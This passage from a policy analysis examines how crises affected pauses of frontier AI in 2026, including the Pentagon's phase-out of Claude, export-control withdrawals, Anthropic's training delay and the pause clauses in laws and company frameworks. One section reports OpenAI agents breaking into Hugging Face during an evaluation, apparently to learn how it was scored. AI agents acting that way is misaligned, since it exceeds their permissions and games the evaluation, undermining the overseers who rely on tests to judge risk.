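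That difference fits the cost route, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the war. Trump's exception covered agencies already using the products and did not mention combat. Removing an embedded model is slow even in peacetime. Scientific American explains that staff have to disconnect each integration separately, and that any replacement must pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer estimated in mid-March that just starting to move away from the products in use in Iran would take more than a month. Still, Trump presumably knew on 27 February that an attack was close, so the war may have influenced the exception.

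### How the deadline moved

In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. She allowed exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Units requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. CBS News reported that only Davies could grant exemptions, even though the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Threat-rigidity theory predicts this kind of centralized control.

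Centralized control didn't make the removal fast, however. Hegseth's original limit would have expired on 27 August and Davies's first deadline on 2 September. On 2 April, Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports these dates and notes that the second memo no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

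The court ruling probably explains the extra month better than the war does. On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the government from enforcing Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The block took effect on 2 April, the date on Davies's second memo. The next day the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports. The stop at civilian agencies had lasted about five weeks. The Pentagon kept removing Claude under a separate law that the California court could not review.

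Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's research, said that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, and had moved Maven "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

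Palantir sells Maven, so Sankar had a reason to say this. Even if he was right, he was describing a gradual replacement, and cutting off the model in the first week of the war might have done serious harm. On the earlier example's scale, the harm from stopping could be 50 on the first day of a war and 10 six months later, once a replacement is running. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake. If the Pentagon had already had a second model, it could have stopped using the first much sooner.

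### What the war meant to the judges

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case continued. The judges refused, although they accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. In their *Order* (2026) of 8 April, they weighed a limited financial loss for one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict".

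In that ruling the war counted in favor of letting the government stop using a system, whereas in February and March it had been a reason to keep the same system running. In both cases the people running the war got to choose. A crisis may therefore do more to keep outsiders from interfering with a decision than to push it toward stopping or continuing. This resembles one of the patterns that 't Hart and colleagues described, in which the executive gains power at the expense of the courts. Judges might defer just as readily to a future government that wanted to keep using a model its developer considered dangerous.

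Anthropic won one of the final rulings and lost the other. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. She noted that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and that the government now accepted that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. But on 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the separate law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without first examining every use of Claude, and that the need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic's side afterwards. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation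 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November.

The four-page memo contains the clearest sign of threat-rigidity in the episode. In it, Michael listed reasons why Anthropic had become more dangerous. One was that its leaders had questioned how the military was using their technology "during a time of active military operations". According to press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the question was about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael still treated the question as evidence of a threat, much as the theory predicts that a group in a crisis will treat dissent as an obstacle. Officials could respond the same way to a developer that discovers a real danger in a model during a war. Lin's explanation,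 that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, could apply even without a war.

### A withdrawal ordered from outside

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, after customers had been without access for 19 days.

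Central control clearly made this stop more likely, since Anthropic had been selling both models and withdrew them only because the government forced it to. A company that recalls its best products loses revenue and may lose customers to competitors, but the officials who order the recall don't bear those losses. However, the order covered only foreign nationals, and with better identity checks both models would have stayed available to Americans. Export controls restrict who may have a technology, and officials can impose them on a model they would happily use themselves.

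The February and June orders came from the same administration. In February, an immediate and complete stop would have hurt the military, which was given six months. The June order mainly hurt Anthropic and its customers. Moving a decision to top officials therefore seems to have no fixed effect on whether a system stops, because their interests replace the developer's and can favor a stop or prevent one.

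The government could also restrict a model without issuing an order. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, Lawfare reports. It is hard to establish what evidence persuades officials to restrict a model or allow it back. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the June order reflected a high estimate of the danger, a low estimate of the harm from stopping, or some other aim.

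### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents caused an emergency by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the *Los Angeles Times* story *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

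The most important facts for the hypothesis are what OpenAI suspended and when it resumed. The company could have halted that one evaluation, which would be a routine repair, or every similar evaluation, all internal use of the model, or even its next training run, which would be a major pause. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes how the industry had responded by mid-September and mentions no suspension at OpenAI. OpenAI may still have suspended something, since companies rarely announce that they have switched off a faulty test. The break-in therefore can't count as either a pause or an override. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, may eventually produce records that settle the question.

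The break-in had a clearer effect on a competitor. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI. White reports that Amodei said two developments had convinced him, the break-in and the industry's growing use of AI models to build better ones. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay, and OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. But neither slowing down nor admitting evaluators is a pause, and White reports no pause by any of these companies.

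Governments responded less than the companies did. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American organizations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow its AI development. The head of China's state security ministry, however, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. The White House took steps that month toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in his November essay. At about the same time, Anthropic decided not to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

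This is roughly what Wilkinson and colleagues' conditions would predict. They expect lasting rules to follow a crisis when it harms all the major powers, and this break-in harmed a single technology company. Their argument also suggests that a small shock would lead to modest international measures like the hotline, though nothing shows that the break-in led to this one. The episode is weak evidence against the idea that any serious warning shot will make developers stop, but we can infer little from it about the effects of a much more harmful incident.

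### A pause without an emergency

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company has also paused some model launches.

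A leading developer can evidently stop something expensive without a crisis forcing it to. But the delay didn't follow a particular warning either, so it isn't evidence of how often Anthropic would pause after one. The delay may also be connected to the July break-in, which happened about four months before the announcement. Amodei said in September that the break-in had helped convince him of the need to slow down. Both of his statements can be true if the break-in changed his general view and nothing specific prompted this delay. In that case the break-in did contribute to a pause, but at a different company and long after the emergency had ended. In the historical cases, too, restraint came mostly after a crisis.

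In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of the six-week delay using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The gain is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, and researchers can presumably keep improving the methods that the delayed training run will use.

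Anthropic's promised 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research has a larger estimated effect than the longer training delay, because it applies to every new frontier model and slows the process by which each one helps to build the next. If the wait applied throughout the period in which AI rapidly accelerates AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland calls the wait "non-negligible" and useful practice, a more favorable judgment than Häggström's. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, and the estimates depend on it lasting.

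These forecasts are very uncertain, and they cover only one benefit of stopping. Six weeks of extra work on security could prevent the theft of the next model even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Lifland objects mainly to the scale. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to get such an agreement.

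### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays the *New York Times* story. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, says they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but it does not announce a pause.

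The NSA asked the companies to stop a line of research, not an AI model. Because this was a request and not an order, declining it broke no rule and was not an override. The companies may have accepted part of what the agency wanted, since restricting access to the findings has some of the same effect as restricting the research to a small team. They could still agree to a pause later.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If others will find the same weaknesses anyway, a pause removes little of the risk and delays repairs. The NSA had more information about the consequences for national security, but it had mixed interests. It protects the US government's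 communications and breaks other countries' codes, so it could gain from keeping a weakness secret for reasons unrelated to public safety.

National security officials evidently don't always push for AI work to continue. In February, the Pentagon's leaders demanded fewer restrictions on what the military could do with Claude, because the restrictions kept it from doing something it wanted to do. In December, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, asked for a pause because the research threatened systems that the government relies on.

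### The five episodes and the theories

| Episode | What set it off | Who decided | What stopped, and for how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop using Claude, 27 February | Contract dispute on the eve of a war | President and secretary of war | Civilian use, for about five weeks; military use, phased out over about seven months | Use in the Iran war during the phase-out |
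| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June | Export controls on foreign users | Commerce Department | All access to both models, for 19 days | Anthropic's other models |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Attack by OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI | Unclear | Frontier development across the industry |
| Pretraining delay, announced 30 November | No incident, by Amodei's account | Anthropic | Pretraining of one model, for at least six weeks | Other research and sales of current models |
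| Cryptography request, early December | Weaknesses that the companies had found | OpenAI and Anthropic | No announced stop to research; restricted access to findings | Cryptography research |

Threat-rigidity theory fits the first episode fairly well. Control moved to a few senior officials, who treated a supplier's question as a danger, and the military kept using the system it knew. But the Pentagon also replaced that system in the middle of a conflict, which a rigid organization should not do. Gilbert's distinction between resource rigidity and routine rigidity fits better. The Pentagon changed its resources by switching suppliers, but it mostly kept its routines, continuing to use Maven and to rely on AI models in military operations.

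The theories' predictions differed most for an incident caused by the AI system itself, and the break-in doesn't yet show which theory is right. Anthropic's later caution is consistent with the theory that failure makes managers search for better methods, but that theory is about how a company responds to its own failure. Anthropic has investigated three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, and these might matter more to its decisions than anything that happened at OpenAI.

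None of the five episodes began with a rival's sudden advance, the kind of crisis for which the theories came closest to agreeing that a pause is unlikely. The episodes therefore do not test the prediction that matters most to competing developers. Anthropic did delay its training, but only amid ordinary competition.

A simpler explanation fits much of the table. Decision-makers tended to stop things when stopping caused them little disruption, and to continue when stopping would have caused them a lot. Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days, while the military took months. The Commerce Department ordered a withdrawal whose burden fell on others. Anthropic delayed a training run rather than interrupting one, and left its current models on sale. This explanation doesn't depend on a crisis changing anyone's judgment. But the pattern is easy to find in hindsight, and in most of these cases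 it is unknown whether the decision-makers weighed the disruption of stopping against the risks of continuing.

### What five cases can establish

A single case can show that something is possible. A company can withdraw a frontier model from every customer and restore it less than three weeks later. A military can replace an embedded model during a war, given several months and other suppliers. A developer can delay an expensive training run without waiting for its competitors to do the same. These examples are useful to anyone designing a pause commitment, because people often doubt that such stops are feasible.

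Five cases are too few to show how often crises prevent pauses. Suppose two had happened in calm conditions and three in a crisis, and only the two calm ones had led to a pause. If crises had no effect, chance alone would still put the two pauses in the two calm cases one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two cases out of five. The real episodes are much less clear-cut, and the outcome of one is unknown.

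The decisions also didn't respond to a shared warning. They followed a contract dispute, a concern about foreign users, an attack by AI agents and a set of mathematical discoveries, and one followed no incident. Only the February order gave many organizations the same instruction at once, and it concerned a supplier more than a danger. If the Pentagon had received evidence in March that Claude was making serious targeting errors, its response would have tested how an acute crisis affects the decision to pause a risky system.

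Finally, the table includes only episodes that a court, a government, a journalist or the company itself disclosed. Lawsuits revealed the Pentagon's decisions in unusual detail, including the wording of private emails, while Amodei is the only source for the reasons behind Anthropic's delay. As with the historical cases, the table omits decisions to pause or not to pause that never became public.

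## What existing commitments and laws say about emergencies

Companies have made written promises to pause, and some laws let officials stop an AI model or make a company keep supplying one. None of the five episodes of 2026 began with a company carrying out such a promise. Whether these promises and laws would hold in a crisis depends partly on five details of their wording: what triggers a stop, who may suspend the rule, on what grounds, for how long, and who reviews the decision.

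An *emergency clause* lets someone suspend a rule in an emergency. For example, the 2014 funding pause exempted "urgently necessary" virus research. Most AI commitments and laws have no such clause. A developer that continues during a war therefore breaks a policy that requires a stop with no exceptions, but not a policy that never requires a stop.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

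That version had a true emergency clause in a footnote. Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible. An ordinary war would not have met this standard. The footnote set no time limit.

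The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would publicly acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the explicit promise to pause. It published the new version three days before President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but it gave competition as its reason. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, and says this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore loosened its commitment before a crisis, in anticipation of pressure. *Responsible Scaling Policy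 v3*, a post written in a personal capacity to defend the rewrite, plays down the change, noting that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it considered that appropriate. But a company can pause without having made any commitment, and a pause commitment is useful because it limits the company's freedom to continue.

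The July 2026 version contains two promises to delay. Both concern models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
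- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will match their precautions, and delay until it does.

A rival's sudden advance would end Anthropic's lead and release it from the first promise without an override. That promise may rarely apply anyway, because the leading US companies are usually close together. If a careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies.

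Both promises also require good evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. When Anthropic is unsure about a rival, the wording favors continuing rather than pausing. A crisis could make such evidence scarcer if companies and governments become more secretive.

A war or a cyberattack would not end either promise, and the current policy has no clause for such emergencies. Anthropic could still get around the promises through ordinary procedures. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They can also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish a change by the day it takes effect, so it could amend the policy in the first week of a war without advance notice.

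Smaller departures are even easier. Anthropic describes its safeguards in Risk Reports every three to six months, and it may depart from those safeguards if it tracks noteworthy deviations and reports them, usually in the next report. Outsiders might not learn of a wartime exception until half a year later. The policy calls for a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but that sentence doesn't mention temporary changes.

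Outside review would mostly come too late to affect a decision in an acute crisis. Reviewers get 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. Anthropic has to use them only when the trust asks, or when a report covers one of these highly capable models and the public version omits important information. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

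### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets firmer triggers for action. OpenAI will not release a model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, but The Decoder reports that management makes the final decision. The framework lets management decide without the group and lets the board reverse management's decision.

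OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgment is valuable because it would let outsiders see an override when it happens. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the other conditions, and no time limit applies.

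This clause is narrower than Anthropic's. If a rival released a much better model with good safeguards, OpenAI would face heavy commercial pressure but could not use the clause. Critics still objected to it when it appeared. Fortune (2025) reported their objections and quoted Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework commits the company to little and leaves the response to Critical abilities unsettled.

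The framework has no exception for war or other outside emergencies, so releasing a High model during a war without sufficient safeguards would violate it. Whether safeguards are "sufficient" is a matter of judgment, however, and managers who want to help in the war might judge them differently than managers would in a quieter time. Their decision would still look compliant on paper. One emergency procedure in the framework favors caution by letting staff ask the Safety Advisory Group to urgently consider a severe risk that develops quickly.

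Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said that if a model approached one of these levels before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or release, or take other precautions. Under later versions, the company can release a model that has reached one of these levels only after an internal body approves a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others, or who would decide that too few had. The framework makes no exception for a war or any other outside emergency.

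### The argument over conditional promises

All three companies have left themselves room to depart from their commitments if their rivals are less careful. Anthropic, which gives the fullest reason, argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says the world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

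Suppose that two companies each have a system with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. If the more careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 2%. For the pause to increase the overall risk, it would have to raise the other company's risk from 2% to more than 3.96%.

Amodei thinks a careful company improves the others by example, partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. The effect is stronger if the careful company leads, so falling behind would weaken it. But Amodei also writes that it works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Both points weaken the case against a short pause, since Anthropic might lose its lead in a six-week delay but keep most of its influence.

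A related argument is that a company adds little to a risk that its rivals have already created. If ten companies each run a 2% risk, as in the example, each adds less than two percentage points to the total and could call its share small, but the combined risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company's Risk Report to set out how it compares with competitors if it relies on such an argument. Both the board and the trust must approve the report if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

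The main reply is that a conditional promise leaves the decision to a company that has reasons to continue. Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead, OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and both stand to lose revenue if they stop. NASA's booster manager was in a similar position when he waived the launch constraint. This doesn't show that a lone pause would be wise, but it suggests that someone else should judge whether the conditions for continuing hold. Anthropic largely agrees. Its policy says third-party oversight of all frontier developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry.

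### Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act does give outsiders that role, within limits. But the European Commission can choose whether to use its power over general-purpose models, so it could leave a worrying model on the market during a war without suspending any rule.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This exclusion is broader than an emergency clause because it also applies in peacetime and nobody has to invoke it. If a system is sold to both hospitals and armies, the Act still covers its civilian use. In an outside emergency, the Commission could therefore act against the civilian version while an army kept using the military one.

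Article 46 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed emergency clause in any of these texts. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that helps run a power grid, a provider normally has to complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A national regulator can allow a specific system onto the market for a limited period while the assessment continues, but only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure.

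The clause waives the procedure, but the regulator must still conclude that the system meets the substantive requirements. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object. In urgent cases, the police or civil protection services can start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

However, Article 46 covers specific high-risk systems and does not let anyone suspend the rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the high-risk rules apply, there is no mandatory assessment for Article 46 to waive.

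California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not require them to pause a risky system, but it gives a company's own promise some legal force, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of these companies.

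Under SB 53, the state also enforces a framework that the developer writes itself. The developer can change this framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the law has no special rule for changes during an emergency. A developer could therefore weaken its framework on the first day of a war and justify the change publicly a month later. The law is stricter about reporting, giving developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports could inform a decision to stop, but filing one does not oblige the developer to stop.

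### American orders and the power to compel

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, sets up voluntary testing. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' ability to attack computer systems to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order bars interpreting this as a license or permit requirement.

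The order doesn't require a stop, so an emergency clause would have nothing to suspend. Its statement of purpose suggests faster use in a crisis, promising that the best technology "is deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats". Officials drew up a framework under the order that may contain more detailed terms, but they have kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework.

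On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team and then an independent evaluator check that the monitoring works, give oversight to an independent committee of its board, and ensure that any problems get fixed.

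The Accord was partly a response to incidents. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that its language about models hacking into other systems followed disclosures by three of the signatories, including four cases at Anthropic. This is some evidence that warning shots lead to new commitments. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord creates no legal duties, and none of the four layers requires a company to stop anything, even while it fixes a dangerous fault.

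Other American policies can make stopping harder. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs agencies to ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on without prior approval. If a developer discovered during a war that a model the army relied on was making serious errors, the developer would need permission under such a rule to withdraw the model or even correct it. The fact sheet gives no grounds or deadline for approval.

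The rule has a reasonable purpose, since a supplier that suddenly switched off a system in combat could get soldiers killed. It also leaves a developer free to delay its next model. The law firm Crowell (2026) expects officials to write the memorandum's requirements into government contracts. It adds that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, so a company that kept objecting could lose its contracts. But the memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, which would make each model easier to stop.

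The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a more direct power to require a company to accept government orders and fill them ahead of its other work if this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The president does not have to declare an emergency first, but the Act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews them. In February 2026, Amodei said that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to remove Claude's safeguards. The administration instead ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

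Lawyers could argue over whether the Defense Production Act covers a paused model. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a developer might claim that a withdrawn model, or one without safeguards, counts as something it does not supply. The government could answer that the company still has the model and could run it within minutes. If the company complied, the Act would protect it from liability for doing so, which could make it hard for California to fine the company for breaking its own safety framework to follow a federal order.

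### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a law that would take some of these decisions away from companies. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, submit to mandatory testing, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It would have to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid what Amodei calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

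Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, agrees that the government should have this power. He expects many problems with it but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. He doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. The group would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models that cross a danger threshold. Officials could probably apply such a limit without first agreeing on how dangerous a particular model is, which would help when time is short.

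Amodei also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He mentions no power to shorten it, so officials who wanted to speed up research during a war would presumably need a new law. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He calls the waiting period a good first step but wants it to be longer.

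Amodei's law would let officials block a model but would not require them to. If they were relying on the model in a war, they could decide that its risk was acceptable, and the company could then cite their decision to justify continuing.

### The five answers for each text

In the table, "allowed" means that the text provides a way to continue despite its own conditions for stopping, and "silent" means that it leaves the matter open.

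| Text | What triggers a stop | Who may suspend the rule | Grounds | How long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | A model that could automate AI research, if Anthropic clearly leads or all its rivals are careful | Allowed: the duty lapses when Anthropic judges that its lead has gone | A rival catching up; silent on war | No limit | Board and trust; outside reviewers in some cases |
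| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | High ability before release; Critical ability during development | Allowed: OpenAI's management | A rival's unsafe release; silent on war | No limit | Board |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A critical capability level without an approved safety case | Allowed: Google DeepMind | Other developers not adopting similar measures; silent on war | No limit | Internal bodies |
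| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No completed conformity assessment | Allowed: national regulators; police and civil protection may act first | Public security, life and health, environment, key infrastructure | Limited, while the assessment continues | Commission and other member states |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A Commission decision | Silent; the Commission need not act | None stated | None stated | EU courts |
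| California's SB 53 | Nothing beyond the company's own framework | Silent; the company may amend its framework | Any reason it publishes within 30 days | No limit | Attorney general |
| June 2026 executive order | Nothing | Silent | None stated | None stated | Nobody named |
| White House Accord | Nothing; companies should fix problems | Silent | None stated | None stated | Outside evaluator and board committee |
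| NSPM-11 | Nothing; a supplier needs approval to disable a system | Officials can prevent a stop | Troops depend on the system | None stated | Nobody named in the fact sheet |
| Defense Production Act | Nothing; the government can compel supply | The president can override a company's pause | National defense | No fixed limit | Courts |
| Amodei's proposed law | Unacceptable risk to the public | Silent | None stated | None stated; an agency may lengthen the waiting period | An administrative process, not yet specified |

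## Whether a pause commitment can survive a real emergency

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not address war or other outside emergencies. A company that wanted to add a rule for them would face a dilemma. If it promises to pause whatever happens, it may have to withdraw a model from hospitals during a cyberattack. It would then either do harm by keeping the promise or break it, and a promise that everyone expects the company to break offers little protection in the meantime. If the company instead lets itself continue whenever circumstances require it, the exception will make the promise meaningless, because continuing will nearly always seem necessary in a crisis.

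People have long tried to bind their own later behavior, which is now called *precommitment*. Seneca described people who, because they became rowdy when drunk, told their servants beforehand to take them away from the party. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional view that people make a decision while calm to prevent emotional ones later.

A pause commitment has the same purpose, but it is weaker because a company's leaders can usually amend their own promise, while the drinker had sober servants who could carry him out. Elster also argued in an earlier book, *Ulysses Unbound*, that people in politics often bind others rather than themselves. Similarly, a board that writes a pause commitment today may be trying to bind a future chief executive who never agreed to it. A decision made calmly in advance can also be wrong. For example, a developer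 may make it impossible to keep a model running and then discover, too late, that patients depend on it.

### Putting a price on the exception

Trade negotiators have the same problem. A government that has promised low tariffs may come under intense pressure from a failing industry when imports surge, and it may abandon an agreement that allows no exceptions. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modeled governments that repeatedly set trade barriers without knowing how much political pressure they will face. In the model, an *escape clause* lets a government temporarily break its obligations if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. Agreements with such a clause are easier to reach and last longer, and the penalty discourages governments from using the clause merely for convenience. This mathematical result about trade supports the logic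 of attaching a penalty to exceptions, but it doesn't show that an AI company would respond to such a clause.

The running example shows how a price could work. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected harm of 20. Suppose this harm would fall on strangers and the company ignores it. Continuing is worth 50 in a genuine emergency, when hospitals need the model, and 15 under ordinary commercial pressure. The company should continue in the first case and pause in the second, but because it ignores the harm, it will continue in both. If it had to pay 30 whenever it invoked the emergency clause, it would still gain 20 by continuing in the emergency but would lose 15 by continuing under commercial pressure, so it would pause in the second case.

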